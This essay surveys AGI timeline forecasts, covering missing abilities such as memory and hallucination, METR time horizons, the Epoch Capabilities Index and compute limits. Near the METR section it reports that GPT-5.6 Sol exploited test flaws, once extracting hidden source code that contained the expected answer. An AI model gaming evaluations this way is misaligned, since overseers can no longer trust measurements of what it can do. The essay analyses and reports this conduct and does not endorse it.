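Cremer and Whittlestone also drew a map of dependencies, which they called preliminary, to guess which milestones would unlock others. They expected the ability to form discrete, symbol-like representations to underlie grammar and mathematical reasoning, and flexible memory to underlie continual learning and acting well when rewards come late. AI systems learned grammar and mathematical reasoning without a separate breakthrough in symbols, although networks may have formed something similar internally. Memory and continual learning are both still weaknesses, so the second guess has held up better than the first.

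### What the best-known sceptics said

The reader who told Conjecture in 2023 that AGI was at least twenty years away cited one of these limitations, difficulty with unfamiliar situations, and thought self-driving cars had shown how hard it is to fix. Nobody can confirm the forecast until 2043, but it is easier to track whether AI is getting better at handling unfamiliar situations.

Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University who once ran Uber's AI laboratory, asked in *Deep Learning* (2018) whether the method was approaching a wall. MIT Technology Review's *The Case Against Deep-Learning Hype* (2018) reported that he had listed ten hurdles, including the need for large amounts of data and a lack of generalisation, and had warned that overselling could bring another AI winter. In Nautilus' *Why Robot Brains Need Symbols*, he stood by his earlier statement that deep learning had no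 obvious way to make logical inferences and would probably struggle with abstract ideas such as "sibling". He thought deep learning could be only part of an intelligent machine.

No AI winter has followed so far, and logic turned out to be a bad example of a lasting problem. An October 2025 paper that Marcus co-wrote gave GPT-5 full marks for deduction. It gave the model no marks for avoiding invented facts or for storing new memories, so Marcus was right that serious weaknesses would remain. His claim that deep learning is only part of the answer is harder to judge, because today's systems combine a neural network with search engines, code interpreters and other ordinary software.

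Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, is more concerned with the physical world. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) cites him among the researchers who think AI may need more fundamental advances to understand intuitively how that world behaves.

Rob Wiblin says in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's interviews dominated discussion inside the industry in the autumn of 2025. Their theme was that AI could not do significant jobs until it became a hundred times more reliable, learnt continually, grew up the way animals do, or gained another major design improvement. One guest, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, put AGI about a decade away and complained of "over-predictions in the industry".

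### A score for ten abilities

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, tried to make such arguments testable. They define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Their checklist has ten abilities, each worth 10 points, and a total of 100 means AGI. The abilities come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of intelligence, which psychologists built from a century of test results by grouping tests on which the same people tend to do well. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) traces the ten to a list of sixteen human abilities, from which Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory ones.

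| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) | What closing the gap needs, according to Khoja and Hiscott |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | – |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | – |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | – |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 | Ordinary engineering |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | Ordinary engineering |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 | A breakthrough |
| Retrieving memories accurately | 4 | 4 | Ordinary engineering |
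| Vision | 0 | 4 | Ordinary engineering |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 | Ordinary engineering |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | Ordinary engineering |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** | |

A third of the 30-point gain came from handling pictures and sound, which the tested version of GPT-4 could not do. Developers can make that sort of gain only once. Long-term storage didn't improve, and without it a model with full marks for everything else would score only 90.

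Khoja and Hiscott sorted the gaps into three categories by the size of the advance each would need: ordinary research and engineering, a "standard breakthrough" on the scale of OpenAI's first reasoning models, and a change as large as the arrival of pretrained Transformers, the networks behind today's language models. They put only long-term storage in the second category and nothing in the third. Khoja, who co-wrote the definition, gave a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95 by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030.

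The evidence on hearing gives some support to the idea that effort is what's missing. A start-up called Sesame AI had far better voice models than the leading laboratories, which suggests that the big companies knew how to improve theirs but had other priorities. The evidence on vision is less convincing because it consists mostly of rising scores.

Gabriel Alfour, one of the two people usually credited with Conjecture's post, also co-wrote the definition. According to the paper, the remaining barriers, including continual learning and hallucination, make a score of 100 unlikely within the next year. That is twice the six months Conjecture allowed for each obstacle. The two statements can both be true if some barriers must be overcome one after another, or if serious work on some of them had barely begun. The second explanation is hard to apply to hallucination, which had been a familiar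 problem for years by then.

The table stops at GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* still used it for frontier-model scores in 2026. A current model would probably score higher on reasoning, because scores on the ARC puzzles have risen so much since GPT-5. The scoring is also coarse. GPT-5 got zero out of four for avoiding hallucination even though it answered many hard questions without making anything up.

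### Whether strengths can make up for weaknesses

When ten scores are added up, a brilliant mathematician with no memory can look like a moderately capable person. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledged that other weightings could be reasonable, and that a system with 90 points and no long-term storage would have a kind of amnesia. They recommended publishing all ten scores alongside the total.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposed a stricter total, based on the generalised mean

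AGIₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ)/10)^(1/p).

With p = 1 this is the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores count for more. As p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, the tenth root of the product of all ten scores, and at p = −1 it is the harmonic mean. For two abilities scored at 100 and 25, the three averages are 62.5, 50 and 40. Fourati averaged the result over every value of p from −1 to 1, which lowered GPT-4's score from 27% to 7% and GPT-5's from about 57% to 24%.

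The stricter measure has its own problem, because its result depends heavily on the number used to replace zeros. A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaced zeros with one millionth, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%. Using a number a thousand times larger, still well under 1%, would multiply that result by the tenth root of 1,000, roughly doubling it.

Fourati pointed out that 24% was close to GPT-5's results on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, where two versions of the model scored about 10% and 18%. The agreement was probably a coincidence, because within months another company's model had passed 84% on those puzzles, while a model with full marks for everything except long-term storage would score a little under 40% on this measure. The choice of average therefore depends mostly on whether an AI can be general without lasting memory, which no formula can settle.

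### Continual learning

A language model generally doesn't retain what it learns on the job, as a new employee would, because developers stop adjusting its parameters when training ends. If it is told on Monday that a customer hates phone calls, it can use that fact while it is in the context window, the text the model is currently processing, but a new session on Friday starts without it. Further training is not an easy remedy, because a neural network learning a second task tends to overwrite what it knew about the first, as psychologists showed in 1989.

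Researchers have therefore worked on the problem for decades, but the leading companies began to emphasise it much more recently. In August 2025 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind named memory as a key missing capability, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that ideas close to existing ones might solve it, such as changing a model's parameters while it works. Even if serious effort began only then, the six-month claim implies a solution in February 2026. In July, Wiblin wrote that, as far as he could tell, "literally no progress" had been made on it. A laboratory might have made progress privately, so his remark is evidence only about public systems.

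In the meantime, developers work around the gap by giving models very long context windows or letting them save notes and search them later. Hendrycks and colleagues call such methods "capability contortions" and argue that long contexts are expensive, can overload a model's attention, and fail when a task depends on weeks of accumulated experience. They suggest one possible replacement, a small add-on set of parameters that keeps changing as the model gains experience.

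The workarounds can still be very effective. On the ARC-AGI-3 games, software that preserved GPT-6 Astra's reasoning and condensed its records was enough for a nearly perfect score. But a job lasts much longer than these games, which end after a few hundred moves. Continual learning is unsolved, though developers have made the lack of it much less of a problem in short projects.

### Learning from few examples

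People often learn a new word or tool from one or two examples, whereas a language model trains on trillions of words. Marcus complained about this need for data. Researchers have been trying to reduce it since at least 2003, when Fei-Fei Li and two colleagues published a method for recognising a kind of object from a single picture.

Language models need huge amounts of data to learn by changing their parameters, but they can pick up a pattern from the prompt with very little. In 2020, GPT-3 learnt simple tasks from a few worked examples in its prompt, and the best models now solve most ARC puzzles from a handful of examples. But what a model learns this way lasts only as long as the text stays in its context, so the problem of learning from little data overlaps with that of continual learning.

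GPT-5 had gaps in 2025 even within a single session. Hendrycks and colleagues gave it half marks for induction (finding the rule behind a set of examples) and none for adaptation, which they test with the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test. In that test the player sorts cards by colour, shape or number without being told the rule, and learns only whether each choice was right.

In July 2026 Wiblin still listed efficient learning among the crucial abilities that current models may mostly lack and that present methods may struggle to teach. Models now learn more efficiently from examples in a prompt than they used to, but in training, developers have mainly compensated for inefficient learning by collecting or generating more data for the skills they care about. That works for programming, where examples are plentiful and a computer can check the answers. It works less well for a job that only a few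 hundred people do.

### Factual reliability

Training a model to produce likely text teaches it to give a likely-sounding date whether or not it has learned the right one. Marking schemes can make this worse. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" scores zero. If each wrong answer loses a point, the same guess averages 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 points, and the model scores higher by answering "I don't know".

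OpenAI's SimpleQA benchmark consists of very specific factual questions, and models can't look anything up. Khoja and Hiscott report that GPT-5 made up answers to more than 30% of them. Anthropic's Claude models made up answers much less often, though still more often than people. A model can improve on this measure by answering more questions correctly or by declining more of them, so a low rate of made-up answers doesn't by itself show that a model has much factual knowledge.

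This is one of the clearest cases against the six-month claim. Companies were already working on the problem when Conjecture's post appeared, and more than two years later OpenAI's leading model still showed it on a test that OpenAI had designed. The difference between companies gives defenders of the claim some hope that known methods can eventually fix the problem, but not that they can fix it in six months.

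Hallucination is less common in the best models, but it isn't solved. Search tools, the usual workaround, make it easier to avoid when somebody has written the answer down, but much of what an employee needs to know is not on the internet. In 2026 an AI managing a café in Stockholm made up the floor plan for its outdoor-seating application.

### Unfamiliar and adversarial inputs

A system can do well on data like its training set and fail when something changes. When an engineer enlarged some ARC puzzles without altering their logic, models did much worse on them. Khoja and Hiscott think a person would hardly notice the difference, and they blame the models' perception more than their reasoning. That is plausible, but a self-driving car that misreads an unusual road is still dangerous even if its reasoning is sound.

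Results from 2026 on how well models handle unfamiliar situations are mixed. GPT-6 Astra did very well on video games it had never seen, which looks like real progress. But it did much worse on a security test once OpenAI removed old flaws that might have been in its training data. Wiblin thinks models are still much weaker than people at generalising far beyond what they were trained on.

Adversarial inputs are harder because somebody designs them to cause failure. In 2013, Christian Szegedy, who also co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*, and several colleagues showed that neural networks could misidentify pictures that had been altered too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers had been working on defences for nine years when Conjecture's post appeared.

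That same month, Kellin Pelrine, an American amateur, won 14 of 15 games of Go against KataGo, a program stronger than any human player. He used a tactic that another program had found by searching for KataGo's weaknesses. Researchers then tried several ways of defending such programs, but in 2024 new attacks still beat the defended versions. KataGo failed even though Go is a narrow task with clear rules, which suggests that an AI can be superhuman on average and still lack the reliability that people take for granted. Models now handle unfamiliar inputs better, but they remain vulnerable to determined attackers.

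### Understanding the physical world

People know that a cup pushed off a table will fall, and they can picture a suitcase from the other side. Researchers have been trying to build machines that act on such knowledge since at least 1966, when a team in California began work on Shakey, a robot that could plan a route between rooms and push boxes.

On part of SPACE, a test of spatial reasoning, GPT-4o scored 43.8% in May 2024 and GPT-5 scored 70.8% in August 2025, against a human average of 88.9%. On MindCube, which tests a sense of location, GPT-4o scored 38.8% and GPT-5 scored 59.7%. But on IntPhys 2, which tests whether a model can tell if the events in a video are physically possible, the best models in 2025 did only slightly better than chance.

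Khoja and Hiscott, who collected these figures, expect ordinary engineering to close all three gaps. The first two trends support this expectation. At the same pace, a model would have reached the human average on SPACE around the middle of 2026. IntPhys 2 fits LeCun's view better, because models perform near chance and there is no trend to extend. For that test, Khoja and Hiscott argue that general progress tends to raise scores on many tests at once, which is reasonable but doesn't establish how long closing the gap will take.

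Some failures in reasoning may come from weak vision. On Raven's Progressive Matrices, an IQ test made of patterns, top models scored 15 to 40 points higher when given written descriptions instead of pictures. With the descriptions, they scored higher than most people.

Robots also need working hands and the ability to cope with clutter. In April 2025, robots from the company Physical Intelligence tidied kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in their training data, though they made mistakes. One of Conjecture's readers had suggested tidying an unfamiliar kitchen as a test two years earlier, and the robots partly passed it. This was a demonstration, and the robots were still far from being able to work unsupervised in any house. Spatial reasoning on a screen has improved quickly, but intuitive physics and household robotics had much further to go in 2025.

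### Driving

Driving combines several of these problems. In DARPA's 2004 desert race, the best driverless vehicle covered about seven miles. Five vehicles finished the following year's race. Google started its self-driving project, later named Waymo, in 2009, and it opened a driverless service to the public in part of the Phoenix area in 2020.

That took eleven years for one favourable area. In August 2023, when Conjecture's six months ran out, California allowed Waymo and its rival Cruise to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. Two months later a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors, which owned Cruise, stopped funding the service in 2024. Waymo kept growing, and by spring 2025 it was providing more than 250,000 paid rides a week across several American cities.

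People who called self-driving cars a failure in 2023 were wrong, as were those who expected them everywhere within months. Part of the delay comes from the need to prove that the cars are safe. American drivers have roughly one fatal accident for every 100 million miles. A fleet would have to drive about 300 million miles without a fatal accident before its owner could be 95% confident that it was at least as safe as human drivers. A thousand cars that each cover 50,000 miles a year would need six years. Simulation and data on minor crashes can shorten this, but a better algorithm would still need evidence that it is safe.

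Driving has been solved in some cities but not for any road in any weather, and even this partial solution took far longer than six months. A defender of the six-month claim can reply that a system that only does cognitive work doesn't need to drive, which is correct under most recent definitions of AGI.

### Coding agents at the end of 2025

Agents were unpopular in October 2025 because people found them too unreliable to use. Wiblin recalls that Karpathy called them "slop" and expected it to take another decade to make them work.

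Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 the next month. In December, tens of thousands of programmers using it through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, reported that they could finally leave an agent alone with a substantial project. Some posted whole games and apps it had built over 10 or 20 hours from a single short prompt. Karpathy wrote that he had "never felt this much behind as a programmer" and compared the new agents to a powerful alien tool.

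None of the abilities that sceptics had called essential had visibly arrived. Wiblin's explanation is that companies used more data and computing power, concentrated on training for code, and made errors at each step less likely, until delegating a well-specified task became faster than doing it. A small improvement at each step can have a large effect on a long task. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time, with no chance to correct itself, completes a 100-step task about 37% of the time. At 99.9%, it succeeds about 90% of the time. Users would see the tool go from mostly failing to mostly working, although only its error rate had changed.

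Real agents correct some of their mistakes, and the mistakes are not independent. METR, which measures the length of tasks that AI can complete, has a rule of thumb for sets of tasks on which a model averages a 50% success rate. The model always succeeds on about a third of the tasks, sometimes succeeds on another third and never succeeds on the rest. If every failure were a random slip, there would be few tasks on which the model never succeeded. So greater reliability explains much of the change in December, but some tasks seem to need an ability that the models didn't have.

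Karpathy's view of coding agents proved plainly wrong within two months. It's less clear that he was wrong about AGI. In his December comments, he discussed programming and did not withdraw his estimate that AGI was a decade away.

### Were the missing abilities necessary?

One conclusion is that sceptics mistook differences between people and machines for obstacles to AGI. A programmer who forgot everything overnight would be unemployable, but an agent that can reread an entire project in minutes may not need to remember it. If this is right, continual learning could remain unsolved when AGI arrives, and the lack of a solution would not be evidence against the six-month claim, because AGI would never have required one.

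The other conclusion is that agents can do without the missing abilities more easily in programming than in most other work. The code records most of what earlier work achieved, so an agent loses less by forgetting. Tests supply the good feedback loop that Sholto Douglas said models need. Inefficient learning matters less because there is so much code to learn from. A manager deciding which customers to pursue has none of these advantages, and much of what she knows was never written down.

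The evidence from 2026 fits this second account better. AI managers have kept a shop and a café open, but both were losing money when Wiblin described them in July. He said models had improved at messy work from catastrophic failure to "mere failure". If that kind of work requires continual learning and better generalisation, the six-month claim already looks doubtful, because researchers had put serious effort into both well before 2026.

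But the improvement also gives the optimists some support, because it happened without a visible solution to any of the named problems. Better performance on code may carry over to less structured work, or developers may find enough workarounds for each job. Wiblin knows of no measurement that shows whether the gap between clean and messy tasks is shrinking, because there is no common scale for the two. If an AI ran a business profitably for years against human competitors, without learning anything lasting from its mistakes, that would be strong evidence that the sceptics had listed the wrong obstacles.

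## Whether progress has been steady enough to predict

If every obstacle fell within six months of a serious effort, a graph of AI ability over time would rise quickly and steadily, with no long flat stretches. Single benchmarks are a poor way to check this, because the best systems soon score close to 100% and the line stops. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* notes, for example, that in 2013 someone could have used past scores to predict how good speech recognition would be in 2015, but not that reading comprehension would take off after 2016. Two measures avoid this problem by putting easy and hard tests on one scale: the time horizon, which the Berkeley non-profit METR has published since March 2025, and the Epoch Capabilities Index.

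### How METR works out a time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The model usually works much faster.

According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR first times professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, who have about five years' experience on average. It hires them to finish each task as quickly as they can, then takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours, while the ordinary average is 2.5 hours. When nobody has finished a task, or METR hasn't asked anyone to try, a researcher estimates the time.

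The set of tasks that METR used for most of 2026 had 228 of them, from one-second questions to projects of more than 20 hours. Each model attempts each task several times and either passes or fails. METR then fits a curve to the results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs, p is the model's chance of success, and METR chooses h and β to best fit the results. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The value of β controls how quickly p falls as tasks get longer.

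The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports METR's first results for that model, a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. Those two numbers imply a success curve with a β of about 0.58, on which the model should succeed on about 96% of one-minute tasks and 30% of 20-hour tasks. Success falls so gradually with task length that the 80% horizon is less than a tenth of the 50% horizon.

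### From four minutes to a working week

The values in the first five rows of the table come from the larger task set that METR (2026) introduced in January. METR calculated those values before a March correction that lowered recent ones by up to 20%.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 to 106 minutes |
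| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Spring 2026 | Roughly 16 hours | Not reliable |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a working week | From a newer set of tasks |

The Mythos figure was at the upper edge of what METR could measure, as Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* noted. METR warns on its page that values above 16 hours are unreliable with that task set, which had no task longer than 30 hours. On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's next update, which added much longer tasks. Its title describes capabilities relevant to AI research as improving rapidly and "getting harder to measure".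 The Astra result comes from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which takes it from The Information.

The horizon has risen with almost every leading model, but the measured growth rate depends on the starting date. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. Using the January 2026 tasks, METR calculated doubling times of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. News reports on the older chart usually give a doubling time of about four months, and Faisal gives 3.6 months for the November update.

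These rates soon lead to very different predictions. In a year, the horizon grows by a factor of 3.6 if it doubles every 196 days, 8 if it doubles every four months, and 17 if it doubles every 89 days. After two years, the fastest rate gives a horizon more than 20 times as long as the slowest.

Suppose the horizon was 16 hours in spring 2026. A working month is about 167 hours, or 10.4 times as long, which takes 3.4 doublings. If each doubling takes 89 days, AI would reach month-long tasks in about 10 months, in early 2027. At four months per doubling, it would take 13.5 months, until the middle of 2027. At 196 days, it would take about 22 months, until early 2028, when Conjecture's five years run out. This is only an illustration, because METR does not vouch for values above 16 hours on the tasks it was then using.

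The original paper predicted that AI would be able to do month-long tasks in about 2030. The horizon kept growing exponentially, as the paper predicted, but within two years the same kind of calculation gave a date two or three years earlier.

Astra allows a rough test of the two rates. Starting from 16 hours in April 2026, doubling every four months would give 38 hours by September, and doubling every 196 days would give 27. Astra's result of about 40 hours, a working week, fits the faster rate better. But METR's error bars have usually been a factor of two in each direction, and the two models were given different tasks, so the result can't rule out the slower rate.

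### How uncertain the values are

In a January 2026 note on the method's limits, one of the main authors at METR wrote that he had no idea whether Claude Opus 4.5's true horizon was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. Timothy B. Lee made a similar point about Claude Opus 4.6 in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026). The model appeared to have twice the horizon of GPT-5.2, released two months earlier, but it solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so METR had little evidence of where its ability ended. Lee concluded that the apparent acceleration might be a statistical artefact.

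The choice of tasks also affects the trend. When METR changed the set in January, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and one version of GPT-4's fell by 57%. The doubling time since 2024 went from 109 days to 89, although the models were much the same. Of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, only 5 had lengths based on timing people, and the rest were estimated. If METR's researchers tend to overestimate long tasks, recent models look better than they are and progress looks faster than it is.

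In March, METR explained an error it had just corrected in its fitting procedure. A penalty on large values of β had made every curve slightly too shallow. For a strong model, a shallower curve crosses 50% at a longer task, so the penalty inflated recent horizons. In the same post, METR tried other reasonable methods on Opus 4.6, whose official horizon was 11 hours 59 minutes. Leaving out publicly available tasks cut it to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because the model was very good at a few public optimisation problems. Allowing for errors in the task lengths cut the original figure by 25 to 40%, though with great uncertainty.

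In one of these experiments, METR changed the data for Opus 4.6 so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The altered model was strictly better than the real one, but its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The real model occasionally fails very easy tasks, and the curve can only allow for those failures by becoming shallower everywhere, which also raises the success rates it predicts for long tasks.

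These problems make any single horizon estimate unreliable, but they have less effect on the date when AI reaches a given horizon. If Opus 4.6's true horizon was 7 hours instead of 12, the estimate was off by about three-quarters of a doubling, or three months at the four-month rate. An error in the rate matters far more, because its effect on the date grows with every year of the forecast.

Cheating has also made models' abilities harder to measure. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the result depended heavily on how METR treated the model's attempts to exploit flaws in the test. METR (2026) detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Counting such a run as a success overstates the model's ability, but counting it as a failure may understate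 it, because the model might have solved the task without cheating.

### What a long time horizon leaves out

METR's tasks are cleaner than most work because they come with clear instructions and a program can usually mark the result. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin lists other differences that METR acknowledges. The tasks involve no other people or agents, and few require economical use of a scarce resource or carry severe consequences for a mistake. Witkin also complains that METR timed a very small and unrepresentative group of people.

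The November update included more open-ended work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Two tests are weak evidence about judgement in general, but AI researchers have to do this sort of work.

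Horizons differ greatly between kinds of task. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied a similar method to tasks outside software, including self-driving and using a computer through its screen. Horizons grew exponentially there too, but those for screen use were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. A 64-fold gap is six doublings, so if screen use improved at the same rate as software, it would trail by two years with four-month doublings and by more than three with 196-day ones. For making coffee in a real kitchen, METR's author put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon at about two minutes.

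The people METR times are also new to the code. A task counts as two hours long if a new employee or a freelancer could finish it in that time, and someone who already knew the project would be faster. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, says they could be up to ten times faster, so a 16-hour horizon might correspond to less than two hours of work for the person whose job it is. He also estimates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on real research tasks of only about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google.

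The horizon at 50% success is useful for comparing models, but employers can't tell from it which jobs they can hand over, since few would accept a worker who failed half the time. Claude Mythos Preview's horizon was about 4 hours at 80% success, and some jobs need at least 98% before automation is worthwhile. METR can't yet measure the horizon at 99%, because that would take about 300 varied tasks in each range of task lengths, with almost no faulty ones.

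In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Gary Marcus and a co-author call it odd to measure a problem's difficulty by how long it takes a person. A calculator multiplies two ten-digit numbers instantly, and a child can put on a sock faster than most robots. METR accepts that human time is a very imperfect guide to how difficult a task is for a model. It is good enough in software to produce a fairly regular trend, but there is no reason to expect the same trend in other kinds of work.

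The trend also may not stay exponential. If AGI can do any task a person can, however long, its horizon is in a sense infinite. A curve that doubles at a constant rate never reaches infinity, so the doublings would have to come faster at some point. METR's author points out that in one well-known forecasting model, changing the assumption about this speed-up can move the predicted arrival of the first fully automated programmer from 2028 to 2050.

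### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's index combines scores from dozens of benchmarks that no single model has taken in full. It gives each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope a, which describes how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. The expected score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))).

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. On a benchmark with D = 140 and a = 0.2, a model with C = 130 should score 12% and one with C = 150 should score 88%. Epoch finds the values of C, D and a that best fit all the published scores. An old model and a new one can be compared even if they have no test in common, because other models have taken some of the tests that each took.

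Epoch set the scale arbitrarily, by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5, and a score of zero has no special meaning. On a given benchmark, a five-point rise multiplies the ratio of marks gained to marks lost by the same factor anywhere on the scale, but its value to an employer may depend on where on the scale it occurs.

The index shows one clear change of pace. In data up to December 2025, Epoch found that the best score had risen about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, at roughly 15 points a year compared with 8. Growth since then has been fairly even. A Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), gives Epoch's later estimate of 14 points a year since the end of 2024, and a rate of 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's internal version of the index. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks,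 but not on software engineering*, Epoch's Jaeho Lee puts Astra at 166, a gain of 16 points over GPT-5 in 13 months.

A single overall score doesn't show differences between subjects. Astra scores 170 on the index's mathematics benchmarks but 164 on software engineering, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scores 167. Overall growth can therefore be steady even when progress is fast in one subject and slow in another.

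The two measures roughly agree. Naam reports that about five points on the index have corresponded to one doubling of METR's 80% horizon. At that ratio, the horizon would double every 4.3 months if the index rose 14 points a year, and every 3.7 months if it rose 16.4. Both are close to METR's recent rates. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the five-point rule comes from the same models and both measures rely on work that a computer can mark.

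Progress in Anthropic's own models has sped up more than progress in the field as a whole. METR, which spent 11 weeks inside the company in 2026, found that scores on Anthropic's version of the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* gives METR's range for the true speed-up as 1.3 to 3 times, allowing for other uncertainties.

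The finding depends partly on models that Anthropic hasn't released. TheZvi accepts in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could be read as showing a single jump at Mythos, with no change in the rate before or after it, though he thinks the internal models rule that out. Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals. METR itself warns that growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. A doubling of the pace at one leading company would still matter for forecasts, because nobody who extended the 2024 trend would have predicted it.

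Neither measure has stayed flat for long since 2023, as one would expect if the six-month claim were true. But both are averages over many abilities, and an average can rise smoothly even if each obstacle lasts for years. Suppose ten obstacles each take five years to overcome, and researchers began work on them at six-month intervals. Once the first is overcome, another follows every six months, and a graph of overall ability shows a steady rise. Yet each obstacle would have lasted ten times as long as Conjecture allowed. The trends therefore support the view that AI will keep improving, but not the claim about individual obstacles.

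### What drove the gains, and whether it can continue

Developers have scaled up several methods in turn. Until about 2022, most of the improvement came from larger pretraining runs, in which models learn to predict text. Training on human preferences then added more to models' usefulness than to their underlying ability. Since the release of o1 in September 2024, laboratories have added reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers and inference scaling, which lets a model reason at length before it answers.

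These later methods suit METR's tasks well. METR's 2025 paper attributes the growth in horizons mainly to models becoming more reliable and better at recovering from their mistakes. Reinforcement learning on long problems gives a model practice at both. But the faster growth that Epoch found began about five months before o1, so reasoning models can't be the whole explanation unless the estimated date is somewhat off.

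Toby Ord argues that reinforcement learning and inference scaling gave a boost that developers can't repeat at the same rate. Expanding reinforcement learning added little to total training computation at first because it began as a tiny part of training. A tenfold expansion raises the total by only 9% if reinforcement learning starts at 1% of the computation, but makes the total 5.5 times as large if it starts at half. Ord also reads OpenAI's published charts as showing that reinforcement learning had to increase 10,000-fold to match the gain from letting a model think 100 times longer.

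The developer has to pay for longer thinking with every answer, whereas a larger pretraining run is a single expense that benefits every later user. Letting a model think for 100 times as long makes each answer roughly 100 times as expensive, and doing that again makes it 10,000 times as expensive as the original. Ord therefore expects a noticeable slowdown from 2027.

Progress showed no sign of slowing in 2026. Epoch's index kept rising at about its earlier rate, and METR's time horizon seems to have doubled at least as fast as before. Companies also returned to pretraining, which Ord's point about the newer methods doesn't cover. OpenAI credits Astra to big bets on both pretraining and reinforcement learning.

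METR's report on Anthropic contains the strongest evidence against him. METR was confident that the company's faster progress did not come from faster growth in training computation, and thought most of the speed-up came from using AI in research. If better methods achieve more with the same computation, rising costs matter less. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful, so outsiders have to rely heavily on METR's judgement.

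The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whom Naam cites, think faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. Spending includes staff and experiments as well as final training runs, so this doesn't directly contradict METR. But if they are right, the recent pace depends on budget growth that can't last long. The 2026 results are evidence against an early slowdown, but they don't yet show whether one will come in 2027 or 2028.

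### Chips, power and money

Some resources take a long time to produce however hard people try. The chipmaker TSMC announced its first factory in Arizona in May 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024. An experienced builder on a familiar site can be faster, but a new factory for advanced chips still takes years. New power supply can take just as long, because in much of the United States a new power station waits years for a grid connection.

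Developers can sometimes avoid long waits. In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI set up a cluster of 100,000 AI chips in Memphis in 122 days, well within Conjecture's six months. The company used an existing building and portable gas turbines, and the chips came from factories that others had built years before. A determined company can therefore get round a local shortage quickly, but in a global shortage of chip factories it can only outbid other buyers.

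A growing industry can outpace chip production for a while by taking a larger share of the chips. Suppose AI uses a tenth of the world's advanced chips, its demand doubles every year and total production grows by 20% a year. AI's share then grows by two-thirds each year and reaches 100% in about four and a half years. After that, AI's chip supply can grow only as fast as total production, so its growth drops from 100% a year to 20%.

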